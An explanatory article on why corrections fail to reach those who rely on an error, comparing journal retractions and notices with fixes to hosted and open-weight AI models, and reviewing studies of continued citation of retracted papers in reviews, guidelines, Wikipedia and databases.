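# Why corrections fail to propagate, from retracted papers to deployed AI models

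## What must happen for a correction to reach the people who rely on an error?

A correction is any change or notice meant to stop people relying on a known error. Journals issue corrections to scientific papers, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) issue them for models, the trained programs behind chatbots and similar products. By the time anyone finds the error, other scientists have usually cited the paper, or other companies have built products on the model. Propagation is the spread of an error, or of its correction, from the original to whatever people built on it. An error spreads as part of something people want. Its correction has to spread later and separately, and it mostly brings extra work to those who receive it. Scientists continue to cite retracted papers, for example.

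Three questions about a correction are easily confused: whether the fix works, whether it reaches the copies, and whether anyone repairs what people had already built on the error. A correction can succeed on one count and fail on another. A journal can publish an accurate notice that hardly anyone sees. A developer can deliver a change to every customer within the hour and find that the fault is still there. A scientist can read a retraction notice and stop citing the paper, but not correct an earlier article of her own that depended on it.

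### What journals issue

Journals have three notices at their disposal, and they differ in how much of the paper survives.

A *published correction* amends a paper without retracting it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals. Its *Corrections and Version Control* reserves this notice for errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. Scientific disagreements and results that better methods later overturned do not qualify. The journal publishes a notice that lists the changes and cites the original. It also posts a new, dated version of the article, archives the old versions and marks them as superseded. Even a coding mistake that shifts numbers throughout an article needs only a published correction if the direction and implications of the results stay the same.

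A *retraction* is a journal's public statement that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The usual test, set by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, is whether the paper is so flawed that its "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon". The librarian Caitlin Bakker quotes this test in Science Editor's *Introducing the NISO Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* recommends that the paper's authors sign the retraction. If they refuse or cannot, the editor may accept one from other responsible people or write it alone. It also says the paper should stay public, with a "retracted" label on the abstract, the full text and the PDF, and that the paper and the notice should link to each other.

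Papers can be retracted for reasons other than wrong results. COPE's criteria include plagiarism, duplicate publication and compromised peer review, according to a summary by Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. The data in a retracted paper can therefore be sound, which matters to anyone deciding what to do about work that used them. If an honest mistake changes a paper's conclusions but the underlying science seems valid, ICMJE allows the journal to retract the paper and republish a corrected version that has passed fresh review.

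An *expression of concern* is a warning that an editor publishes about a paper while doubts about it are unresolved. According to the Retraction Watch article *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's current guidance recommends one when the doubts are substantial and credible but the editor lacks the information to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when an investigation will take several months. The editor may later correct the paper, retract it, or find that it needs no change. Sometimes nobody can resolve the doubts, and the expression of concern stays up permanently. Readers who depend on the paper are then left with a reason to doubt it but no instructions about what to do.

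### What a model is made of, and where it goes

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes a model as layers of connected processing units, with each weight giving the strength of one connection. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody writes facts into the model by hand, so an editor can't correct a false claim about a drug by finding its line in the file and deleting it.

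The first and longest stage of training produces a *base model*, which developers use to make other models. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. A developer is unlikely to repeat all that to fix one error, so developers nearly always make corrections afterwards, on top of the finished weights.

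From there, a model can reach users in several ways. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet. For instance, a shop's customer-service chatbot may send every question to another company's model. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, keep and change. Each download is a complete working model that its holder can use without ever contacting the developer again.

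People who want a model for a particular job usually start from an existing one. *Fine-tuning* is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as legal documents or text in a minority language. A *derivative* is a model made by changing a base model's weights, usually by fine-tuning. One release can have many derivatives, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to plan for a distribution of possible variants when they release weights. Some providers of hosted models also let customers fine-tune them, and these derivatives can stay on the provider's computers, where the provider can later correct them.

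*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the written reasoning of its large R1 model to train smaller students, and some researchers have trained students on as few as 1,000 examples. The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so it works even when the teacher's weights are secret. The student has its own weights, so a later repair to the teacher does not change the student.

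The last route is through *published text*. People paste a model's output into articles, web pages and computer code, where it has no connection to the model that produced it. Developers collect training data from across the internet, so an error in that text can enter a later model that shares no weights with the first.

### Five steps

A dependent is anyone or anything that relies on the original, such as a reader, a later paper, a product or a derivative. A full correction takes five steps.

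1. Someone finds the error.
2. Someone with the authority to do so issues a notice or a fix.
3. The notice or fix reaches the dependents.
4. The dependents act on it.
5. They, or others, repair what they had already built.

Finding an error does not guarantee a correction. ICMJE accepts that an editor may reasonably leave a paper uncorrected if, for example, it is more than ten years old, because the authors or data may be out of reach and the correction would matter less to practice. Corrections can also be delayed, while more people come to rely on the paper. COPE asks for retraction notices "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many faulty papers, told Retraction Watch that this was too vague and that a notice, which can take many months, should appear within a few weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that cases vary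 too much for a fixed period. They can both be right, because Grey was complaining about the wait after the decision and Chescheir was describing the time it takes to reach one.

The developer of an AI model has a wider choice of remedies than an editor. *Model editing* changes a model's weights to alter a chosen fact or behaviour while keeping the rest the same. A *patch* is a small addition or weight change, distributed separately, that corrects a model already in use. A *rollback* replaces a faulty release with an earlier one. *Withdrawal* ends further supply but leaves existing copies in place. A *recall* is an effort to return, disable or take out of service a model already supplied to users, though the word has its own meanings in law.

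Librarians used to alert readers to retractions by keeping lists of retracted papers at the reference desk and marking the printed volumes by hand. Now a paper appears on many websites, and each has to show whether it has been retracted. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which sets technical standards for publishers and libraries, addresses this in a recommended practice, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). It starts from the premise that a retraction corrects the record only if people learn of it and understand it. Under the practice, as Science Editor describes it, publishers notify the databases and other services that carry the paper, and "RETRACTED:" goes in front of the title. These steps can inform readers who come across the paper again. But a scientist who read it two years ago and has no reason to look it up may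 never see the label.

Acting on a correction takes work, even for someone who has read the notice and agrees with it. Google Cloud's *Model versions* advises customers to test every mission-critical feature before moving to a new version of a hosted model. A small company may decide to tolerate the error rather than do that testing.

People forget the repair step. COPE provides for one case of it. According to Science Editor, a journal may have grounds to retract a systematic review, which pools the results of many studies, if the review's conclusions rely on content that another journal has corrected or retracted. But the review has its own readers, so its retraction must go through the same five steps to reach them.

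### Live references and copies

Whether a fix arrives automatically depends on whether the user relies on a live reference or a copy. A *live reference* is a link to an original that its owner can change, and users consult that original afresh each time, so they get the fix without doing anything. A *copy* is a separate object that stays the same until someone changes it. The owner can therefore fix the original once for a thousand users with live references, but a thousand copies must each be fixed separately, and the owner of the original usually cannot change any of them.

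Hosted models offer live references called aliases, which are names that a customer's program uses to call a model. An auto-updated alias at Google Cloud always points to the latest stable version. For example, "gemini-2.0-flash" pointed to release 001, and a newer stable release would replace it without any change to the customer's code. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name "gpt-5.6" similarly routes requests to one particular model in that family. A customer can instead use the full numbered name to keep a *pinned version*, a fixed release that stays in use even when a newer one exists. An alias delivers a new release's faults along with its fixes, so a hospital that tested its software on one version may not want that version replaced automatically. But a pinned version, like a copy, does not receive the fixes in later releases. The provider still runs the pinned version, however,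 and can retire it, which it cannot do with a downloaded model.

Nobody can force a correction onto model weights that people have downloaded. Websites that host models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but people who already have the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that those who host a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

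Many things are part copy and part live reference. Crossref, a membership organisation that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly works, provides a button called Crossmark, which publishers place on web pages and inside PDFs. The text of a downloaded PDF doesn't change, but a reader who is online can click the button to see any correction or retraction issued since the download. Crossref's *What content can be registered with the Crossmark service?* warns that the button's presence does not mean the document is up to date; the reader has to click it to check. The publisher also has to add the button before anyone knows that the paper will need correcting, because a PDF saved without it gives the reader no way to find out about a later correction. Crossref therefore requires publishers who use the button to put it on all their new content.

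An AI system can also combine a copy with a live reference. Its weights work like a copy because they reflect the training text as it stood when the developer collected it. If the system also consults a database when it answers, the database is a live reference. An editor can correct a database entry in a minute, but that doesn't change the weights.

Live references also have a weakness, because the owner can change the original without notice. New readers then get the right text, but someone who quoted the old text gets no sign of the change and so doesn't know to correct work that relies on it. Crossref's *Participating in Crossmark* advises publishers against replacing an article in place because this obscures the scholarly record.

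### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that an original has 1,000 dependents, each with its own copy, and that someone has already found the error and issued a notice. Of the dependents, 60% are on the list where the notice appears, 50% of those see it, and 30% of those who see it act:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 90

Of the 1,000 dependents, 60% are on the list, 50% of those see the notice, and 30% of those who see it act. That leaves 910 with the error, even though none of the three rates looks disastrous. The weakest rate offers the most room for improvement. Putting every dependent on the list would raise the number corrected from 90 to 150, while getting everyone now on the list to see the notice would raise it from 90 to 180. If everyone who now sees the notice acted on it, 300 would be corrected.

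A second generation of dependents draws on the first generation, not on the original. Each one gets the correction only if the dependent above it did, which has a 9% chance, and if the correction then passes the same steps again, which has another 9% chance. Since 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, about 8 in 1,000 are correct. In a third generation, fewer than 1 in 1,000 are. The rate falls because each generation has to get the correction from the one before it. If the second generation could get the notice directly from the original at the same rates, 90 in 1,000 would be correct there too, and if both generations used live references throughout, the fix would reach all of them.

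The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so passing one does not change the chance of passing the next, and that the second generation does as well as the first. Real dependents don't behave this way. A developer careful enough to sign up for notices probably also reads them and acts on them. Suppose each of the three percentages described all 1,000 dependents, so that 300 were willing to act. If all 300 were on the list and read their notices, 300 dependents would be correct, but if none of them saw a notice, none would be.

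Also, the 90 dependents stopped relying on the error, but they did not necessarily repair the work they had already based on it. For example, a company among them may have replaced its faulty model but never gone back to the reports it wrote with the old one.

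## How much are retracted papers still cited and used?

Scientists cite a paper much less often after a journal retracts it. One large comparison with similar papers found a drop of about 60%. But most of the remaining citations don't mention the retraction, and some retracted results reach medical reviews and treatment guidelines.

### How far citations fall

Comparing a paper's citations before and after its retraction can mislead, because citations also change with age. They usually climb for the first few years and decline after five to ten. If a journal retracts a paper just as its citations are about to decline anyway, the decline can look like an effect of the retraction. If the journal retracts it within months of publication, citations may rise afterwards because the paper is new.

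Researchers deal with this by comparing retracted papers with controls, which are similar papers that no journal has retracted. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, did so for more than 3,000 retracted papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They drew each control at random from the same journal and year as a retracted paper, then counted citations for up to five years on either side of the retraction. The retracted papers fell from 4.85 citations a year to 1.93, while the controls rose from 3.88 to 4.73. Because the retracted papers had started out ahead, the loss is larger than the final gap between the two groups:

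(1.93 − 4.85) − (4.73 − 3.88) = −3.77

So retraction cost the average paper almost four citations a year. The effect of age becomes clear when early retractions are separated from late ones:

| Average citations per paper per year | Before retraction | After retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers retracted within two years of publication | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Their controls | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Papers retracted later | 5.46 | 2.15 |
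| Their controls | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Early retraction reduced papers' citations by about 70% relative to what would be expected from the controls. Their citations still more than doubled after retraction because the papers were only starting to attract readers. Papers retracted later ended up with fewer than half as many citations as their controls.

Individual cases are easy to misread in the same way. Kühberger and colleagues give a paper in the journal *Science* as an example of a failed retraction. It received 232 citations in the two years before its retraction in 2007 and 1,192 afterwards, but the second figure covers about 15 years, so its citations fell from roughly 116 a year to about 80. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of papers on short genetic molecules that may serve as signs of disease, has a similar problem. Of the 792 retracted papers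 with any citations, 78% were cited at least once after retraction, and 30% were cited more after it than before. The reviewers suggested that retraction did not reduce citations, but they had no controls, and a paper retracted soon after publication will usually have most of its citations still to come.

Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, had already found an "immediate, severe, and long-lived decline" in citations after retraction. They studied 677 biomedical retractions from 1972 to 2006, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing. They compared each retracted paper with the papers printed immediately before and after it in the same journal, as Clancy explains in *Does Science Self-Correct?* Two studies with different samples and ways of choosing controls have therefore found that retraction has a large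 effect.

### One author's flagged and unflagged papers

Hugo Studd and three colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2026 study of 172 clinical trial papers by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. Retraction Watch describes their work in *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. In 2019, members of the team had written to the journals about all 172 papers, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and other faults. The journals retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 38, attached some other notice to 41 and left 70 with no warning. Studd and colleagues could therefore compare flagged papers with unflagged ones by the same author that had drawn similar complaints.

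Citations to both groups rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and then declined at similar rates. The team found little evidence that any kind of notice made a meaningful difference. They suggest this is because the notices appeared on average five years after publication, when the trials were probably already embedded in the literature and in databases.

Delay can't be the whole explanation, because Kühberger and colleagues found a large drop even among papers retracted more than two years after publication. The results may disagree because only 23 of Asemi's papers had been retracted. Most of the notices were milder, and an estimate from so few papers is imprecise. The controls may also have hidden an effect. A scientist who hears that a journal has retracted one of Asemi's trials may start to avoid all of them, including the 70 with no notice, so citations to both groups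 would fall together. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in a study of more than 1,100 retractions. Earlier papers on related subjects lost 5% to 10% of their citations afterwards, and more when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct.

Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who studies retractions, told Retraction Watch that the case study was valuable but that she was not convinced its result would hold for other authors. Studd's team replied that the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers, so a few careless journals probably did not produce the result. But the papers all share one author, one field and one reputation, so the larger studies are a better guide to the usual effects of retraction.

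### Citing a paper as valid, or as a warning

A citation count includes both papers that build on a retracted result and papers that warn against it. Telling them apart requires reading the sentences that contain the citations.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that only 722 (5.4%) of 13,252 passages citing retracted biomedical papers after their retraction acknowledged the retraction. Each passage was a sentence or table cell from a freely available article. They excluded citations from the calendar year of the retraction, since papers take months to get through a journal and authors need time to find out. To identify acknowledgments, they searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the results by hand. Their count was generous,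 because if an article mentioned the retraction once, they counted all its passages about that paper as acknowledging it.

The share of scientists who knew about a retraction could be higher than 5.4%, because someone who learns of it and drops the citation leaves no passage to count. The sample therefore leans heavily towards people who never found out, which is how citations can fall sharply while almost all of those that remain don't mention the retraction. Authors who don't mention it may not have relied on the result either, since many citations are passing mentions in an introduction. Still, Hsiao and Schneider found that authors cited retracted papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after retraction, which suggests that they were using them for the same purposes.

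Even the authors who acknowledged a retraction were seldom issuing a warning. Hsiao and Schneider sorted the 722 passages by purpose:

- 453 presented the retracted paper as related work, part of the history of the subject;
- 62 used it as an example of problematic science;
- 40 described an attempt to reproduce it;
- 35 explained why a review had left it out;
- 20 used something from it, such as a method.

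The remaining passages served other purposes, such as studying retraction itself. Sorting the passages took judgement, and a second reader who sorted 100 of them had a different idea of what counted as an example of problematic science. The "related work" group is also mixed. One article in it described the benefits reported in a vitamin trial, then said the findings had been retracted over doubts about the data. Another mentioned the retraction of a cancer study but said further evidence supported its findings.

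Notorious papers are an exception. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, was fully retracted in 2010. Kühberger and colleagues counted 642 citations in the 12 years before the retraction and 867 in the 12 years after. Many authors were writing about the paper because it was discredited, so the higher count doesn't show that the retraction failed completely. An earlier study summarised by Hsiao and Schneider found that 360 of 502 citations from 2011 to 2018, or 72%, documented the retraction.

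An obscure paper, by contrast, can be cited more after it is retracted. In 2005 a journal published a clinical trial reporting that omega-3 fatty acids reduced signs of inflammation in patients with chronic lung disease. The journal retracted the trial in 2008 because the data were falsified. Schneider and her team found scientists still citing it 11 years later, according to the University of Illinois news release *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021). Citations had increased after the retraction, perhaps because this appeared to be the first randomised trial on a question that few people had studied, so scientists had little else to cite.

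Schneider's team could read the context of 112 citations made after the retraction, and 96% of them did not mention the retraction. More than 41% of the citations that did not mention it described the trial's methods or results in detail, which Schneider takes as a sign that the citing authors were using the trial to support an argument. Hsiao and Schneider report that the team traced 35 of the detailed citations one step further and found 161 citations of the articles that contained them. In 23 of the 161, the authors relied on information from the falsified trial without citing it directly, so a reader checking those articles' reference lists would not find the retracted paper.

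### Retracted trials inside medical reviews

Doctors rarely base treatment on a single trial. They look to systematic reviews, many of which contain a *meta-analysis*, a calculation that combines the results of several studies into one weighted estimate. Anyone with the data can measure the harm from a retracted trial by removing it and repeating the calculation.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, did this on a large scale in a project called VITALITY. They began with 1,330 retracted randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive which treatment. They searched for every systematic review that had included one of those trials in a meta-analysis, and found 847. About a quarter of the trials had entered at least one review. The team reproduced 3,902 of the original meta-analyses, removed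 the retracted trials and recalculated the results:

- In 8.4% of the meta-analyses, the combined effect changed direction, for example from favouring a treatment to favouring its alternative.
- In 16.0%, the result gained or lost statistical significance, the conventional threshold for treating a finding as unlikely to be due to chance alone.
- In 15.7%, the size of the effect changed by more than half.

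The results of about one in five meta-analyses changed in direction, significance or both. Small meta-analyses were the most likely to change because each trial carries more weight in them.

The significance figure is the hardest to interpret. Removing any trial, sound or not, leaves less data, and that alone can move a result across the significance threshold. One reader made this point in an online letter to The BMJ (a *Rapid response*) and found the changes in direction and size more worrying. Xu and colleagues did not test this by removing sound trials at random, but they did divide the meta-analyses by reason for retraction. This could have served as a rough check, since a trial retracted for something other than data problems may have perfectly good data. The results for the two groups look almost identical. However, the published percentages and error margins for trials without data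 problems exactly match those for a different subgroup, outcomes that measured a treatment's benefits. This may be a copying error, so the comparison is weak evidence.

An earlier study, *What difference might retractions make?* (Fanelli, Wong and Moher, 2021), found much less damage. The study recalculated 50 meta-analyses without their retracted studies. In 48 of them, the new estimate stayed within the original 95% confidence interval, the range of values plausible given the original data. On average the estimates hardly changed, and Fanelli and colleagues concluded that the harm to knowledge was contained.

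The two studies disagree partly because they used different tests. One of Xu and colleagues' examples is a meta-analysis that compared how many mature egg follicles patients developed on the fertility drugs letrozole and clomiphene. With all four trials included, the difference was −0.40 (confidence interval −1.68 to 0.89). Without the one retracted trial, it was 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23). The result changed in both direction and significance by Xu and colleagues' standard, but little changed by Fanelli and colleagues' standard, because 0.20 lies well inside the original interval. Both descriptions are accurate, though a reader who looked only at the original estimate would have had the direction wrong.

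The samples also differed. Fanelli and colleagues took one meta-analysis from each review, and 49 of the 50 contained only one retracted study. Xu and colleagues counted every outcome and subgroup separately. In 5% of the meta-analyses they identified, every study had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence. They treated these as a special case of a changed result, but Fanelli and colleagues' test could not detect such cases.

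Individual results varied considerably around Fanelli and colleagues' average. The original estimates ranged from about half to almost three times the recalculated ones, and changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Studies retracted over problems with data, methods or results had tended to inflate the combined effect, while those retracted for other reasons, such as plagiarism, had tended to lower it. This pattern is fragile because there were so few cases, and it was no longer statistically significant when Fanelli and colleagues left out two extreme values.

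A third study, by Graña Possamai and colleagues (2025), falls between the two. It removed retracted studies from 173 meta-analyses and found that the statistical significance of the result changed in 18, about 10%, according to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors. Occasionally the effect is large. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* mentions a meta-analysis in which the drug ivermectin appeared to reduce deaths from COVID-19, a finding that disappeared when two publications were removed. A retracted trial will usually make little difference to a review of many large studies, but it can determine the result when there is little other evidence.

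### Could the reviewers have known?

Many reviewers could have known about the retractions. Of the 847 reviews that Xu and colleagues found, 38% appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. A few of those may have been in press when the notice came out, but Fanelli and colleagues allowed for that by looking at retractions at least a year old. They found 156 meta-analyses that cited such a study, 74 of them only as background. In the other 82, the study was a candidate for the calculation. The reviewers excluded it because of the retraction in 21 cases and for unrelated reasons, such as overlapping data or missing information, in another 21. The remaining 40 included the study or appeared to.

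Most of the reviews in Xu and colleagues' sample were published before any of their trials had been retracted. The reviewers had done nothing wrong at the time and could only fix the problem by correcting the finished review, which most never did. Even reviewers who had missed an existing retraction rarely corrected their work. A letter in The BMJ cites a study by Kataoka and colleagues of 127 reviews and guidelines that had used already retracted trials without caution, none of which was corrected after publication.

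Retracted papers are still cited outside medicine too. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that about 30% of the retracted papers in its sample had been cited by at least one systematic review. The study did not recalculate the reviews, so the effect on their conclusions is unknown.

### From reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues next looked for guidelines that had used the 68 most badly affected reviews. In these reviews, removing retracted trials changed both the direction and the significance of a result, or reversed a result that stayed significant. The team found 157 guideline documents that drew on them, including formal clinical guidelines and expert consensus statements.

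The 157 guidelines are not necessarily wrong. The team did not work out what each panel would have recommended without the retracted trials, and panels also weigh other evidence and patients' preferences. For example, one guideline cited a review of drugs against nausea after surgery that had compared droperidol with granisetron using 19 trials, 16 of them now retracted. Removing the 16 changed the result, but the guideline had not used that comparison. The fertility review is more worrying because a 2019 Canadian guideline advised against offering drugs of letrozole's type alone, on the grounds that they were no better than clomiphene. But the changed result concerned follicles, and a difference in follicles may not mean a difference in pregnancies.

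The search also missed some guidelines because it covered only documents in English and left out guidelines that had used a retracted trial directly rather than through a review.

A larger gap is that all these figures count only trials that journals have retracted. In another of the letters, Alison Avenell, Mark Bolland and Andrew Grey, who worked with Studd on the Asemi papers, gave figures for 157 of those trials. The 22 retracted trials had 289 citations in reviews, guidelines and consensus statements, about 13 each, and the other 135 had 1,989, about 15 each. If the team's concerns about the unretracted trials are justified, most of the doubtful evidence in this group reached doctors through unretracted papers.

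### Wikipedia

Retracted papers also reach the general public through Wikipedia. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of English Wikipedia articles. Editors added 51.5% of these citations before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text, so 71.6% needed repair at some point. Editors added the remaining 28.4% with the retraction clearly stated.

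When Wikipedia's editors cited a paper that had already been retracted, they acknowledged the retraction about 59% of the time. In Hsiao and Schneider's biomedical articles, 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction did so. The samples are very different, and a retracted paper may well appear on Wikipedia because it caused a scandal, but Wikipedia's editors still don't seem especially careless about new citations.

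Wikipedia editors are slow to repair existing citations to retracted papers. The citations that needed repair stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years, counting from the retraction or from the date an editor added the citation, whichever came later. Readers see the current version of a Wikipedia article, but its sentences about a paper don't update automatically when a journal retracts that paper. Anyone can correct them within minutes, but somebody has to notice the retraction first.

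Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the main text. They did not count the warnings that a program called RetractionBot adds to the reference list, since many readers never look there. Some readers could therefore have seen a warning long before the 3.68 years were up. Citations that the bot had flagged were corrected sooner, which fits the idea that its warnings prompt human editors to act, though the study can't prove it.

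Editors took longer to correct references to retracted papers that were heavily cited in academic work. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. Using a rougher keyword search, they estimated that articles citing retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had received more than 250 million views by October 2024. That figure includes views by readers who never reached the citation.

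## Why do retraction notices fail, and does telling people help?

Retraction notices often come years late and appear where the people who need them no longer look. Databases do not reliably record which papers journals have retracted, and scientists gain little by correcting their own work. Emailing the people affected achieved little in two randomised trials. In one, the emails had no detectable effect on later citations. In the other, only about a tenth of the affected publications had a public correction a year later.

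### Delay before the notice

Journals typically retract a paper about 2.4 years after publishing it, according to 文 (2026), *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily that takes the figure from Retraction Watch's database. That figure includes both the time before anyone noticed the error and the time the journal took to act. Because journals rarely disclose when they learned of a problem, nobody can separate the two across the whole literature. Outsiders who report a problem know when they reported it, so they can tell how long the journal is taking. Two years after his team reported Asemi's trials to journals in 2019, Andrew Grey told Retraction Watch that the response was "pretty slow".

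Delay matters because people who have already used a paper may never look it up again. In November 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, published *Corrections and Retractions*. The report sets targets for editors, counted from when they learn of a concern. They should assess the concern within 4 weeks. By 12 weeks they should have published at least an interim notice or be deciding what to do, and they should resolve most cases within 25 weeks. The report also advises editors to keep their review separate from any university investigation into misconduct. An editor can establish that a graph is wrong without knowing whether anyone falsified it.

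These targets are not binding. C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois, called them sensible and useful but noted that some of the report's other advice repeats familiar norms that are hard to enforce. The report also recommends that journals disclose when they learned of each problem, which would at least let researchers measure the delay.

### Saved files and copied references

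Many scientists work from PDFs they downloaded months or years ago, and those copies aren't marked when the paper is later retracted. *RetractoBot*, the website of a Bennett Institute project at Oxford that emails authors about retractions, says that people who have cited a paper can't learn of its retraction unless they happen to see the notice. That is a little too strong, since some software now gives alerts, but it is true of anyone who doesn't use such software.

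Some authors copy a reference from someone else's article without opening the cited paper, so they never visit the page where the retraction notice appears. It is hard to measure how often this happens because a copied reference looks the same as one from an author who read the paper. The closest evidence comes from the falsified omega-3 trial, whose results spread partly through authors who did not cite it directly.

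### Status lost between databases

Scientists find most papers through databases, each of which keeps its own record of the paper. When a journal retracts a paper, the publisher has to send out the change, and each database has to accept, store and display it. The retraction can be lost at any of these steps. *Retraction without Traction*, by Stade and Williams, points out that OpenAIRE, a European Union project that combines research records from many sources, has no field for retraction. At best, a user sees "RETRACTED:" in the title. Crossref already supplies the missing information in a form that OpenAIRE could use.

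*Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared the retraction records of Crossref, Retraction Watch and two large citation databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 items that at least one source listed as retracted, only 1,593 (3%) were listed as retracted in all four. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because no database covers every journal, and Scopus can't mark a paper it doesn't contain.

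A fairer figure is 21%, or 10,512 items, for which at least one source recorded a retraction while another covered the same item without recording one. Scopus had no retraction mark on 32% of the items it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science. The 21% may miss some errors, because an item that only one source covers can't produce a disagreement.

It may also include some false alarms. The team checked 201 items by hand and found 115 retracted papers, 59 retraction notices and 27 items that were neither. If a notice is listed as a retracted paper, a database that correctly labels it as a notice will appear to have missed a retraction. The mix-up is still a fault, because software that relies on such a list may flag the notice instead of the paper.

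Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024) repeated the exercise with July 2024 data in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*. By then, 208 items that Crossref had marked as retracted in April 2023 had lost the mark, although Crossref still covered them. Si, Salami and Schneider (2025) checked each one on its publisher's website for *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023*. Some such losses may be proper corrections, since not everything on the April 2023 list was a retracted paper. A wider study, *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, compared 11 databases and 85,392 items. Agreement was low even though the study counted only the items that each database covered.

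While these comparisons start from the databases, Bakker, Reardon and colleagues (2024) started with 441 retracted public health papers and looked for them as a reader would. For *Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health*, they searched 11 databases and other services and found 2,841 records, fewer than half of which said the paper had been retracted. Fewer than 5% of the papers were marked as retracted everywhere they appeared.

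The 5% figure is the more striking of the two but the less informative. The average paper had about six records. If each record had an independent 50% chance of being marked, all six would be marked for fewer than 2 papers in 100 (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). A reader needs a mark only on the record she looks at, and her chance of seeing one there was a little under half.

That chance depends heavily on the database. In a later test, Bakker, Reardon and colleagues searched eight health databases for 43,544 retracted papers from Retraction Watch's list (*Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*). PubMed's indexing marked 94.6% of the retracted papers it contained as retracted. The figure was 40.6% for Embase.com, which covers medicine and drugs, and 34% for PsycINFO, which covers psychology.

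Even a reader who finds the notice may not learn enough from it. None of the public health notices met all the criteria that Bakker's team took from COPE and Retraction Watch. Bakker told Retraction Watch, in *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’*, that no requirement was met by every notice, not even easy ones like being free to read and being labelled as a retraction. If the notice gives no reason, a reviewer can't tell whether the paper's data are false or the journal retracted it for a problem that leaves the data sound.

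Bakker also said that she had seen no meaningful improvement for people searching the literature in about eight years of work on the subject. She co-wrote an earlier study, described in The Publication Plan's *Inconsistency in retraction notices across bibliographic platforms* (2018), which found that only 10 of 144 retracted mental health papers (7%) were marked as retracted on every platform. The two studies give no sign of progress, but they don't establish a trend because they covered different fields and services.

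### Little reward for correcting one's own work

An author is often the person best placed to report an error, but has good reasons not to. The word "retraction" covers both honest mistakes and fraud, so an author who admits a mistake may look like a cheat. Slides published by the National Academies quote a 2018 analysis in *Science* that found nearly 40% of retraction notices did not mention fraud or other misconduct. The slides also quote a proposal by the biochemist Bruce Alberts and colleagues to use two terms, "voluntary withdrawal" and "withdrawal for cause".

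Randy Schekman, the cell biologist who chaired the committee behind the Academies' 2026 report, said one of its main aims was to lower the psychological barrier to correcting honest mistakes. Small rewards exist too. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) advertises the Ctrl-Z Award, a $2,500 prize for scientists who find substantial errors in their own published work and take meaningful steps to correct the record. So few people can win it that it is unlikely to change many authors' decisions about correcting their work.

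The Academies paused the release of their own report when they learned that some references in an advance version had authors' first names wrong, and published it five days late. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), staff had added references after the main fact-check, and nobody had checked the final list. This correction was easy to make and came before many people had relied on the report, but an author who finds a serious error five years after publication has much more to lose.

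### Emailing people who had cited a retracted paper

If people keep citing retracted papers because they don't know about the retractions, telling them should help. In *RetractoBot*, Wartolowska, Irving and colleagues (2019) published their plan for a trial of this idea and wrote that others had thought it too challenging to attempt. The trial eventually ran on a very large scale.

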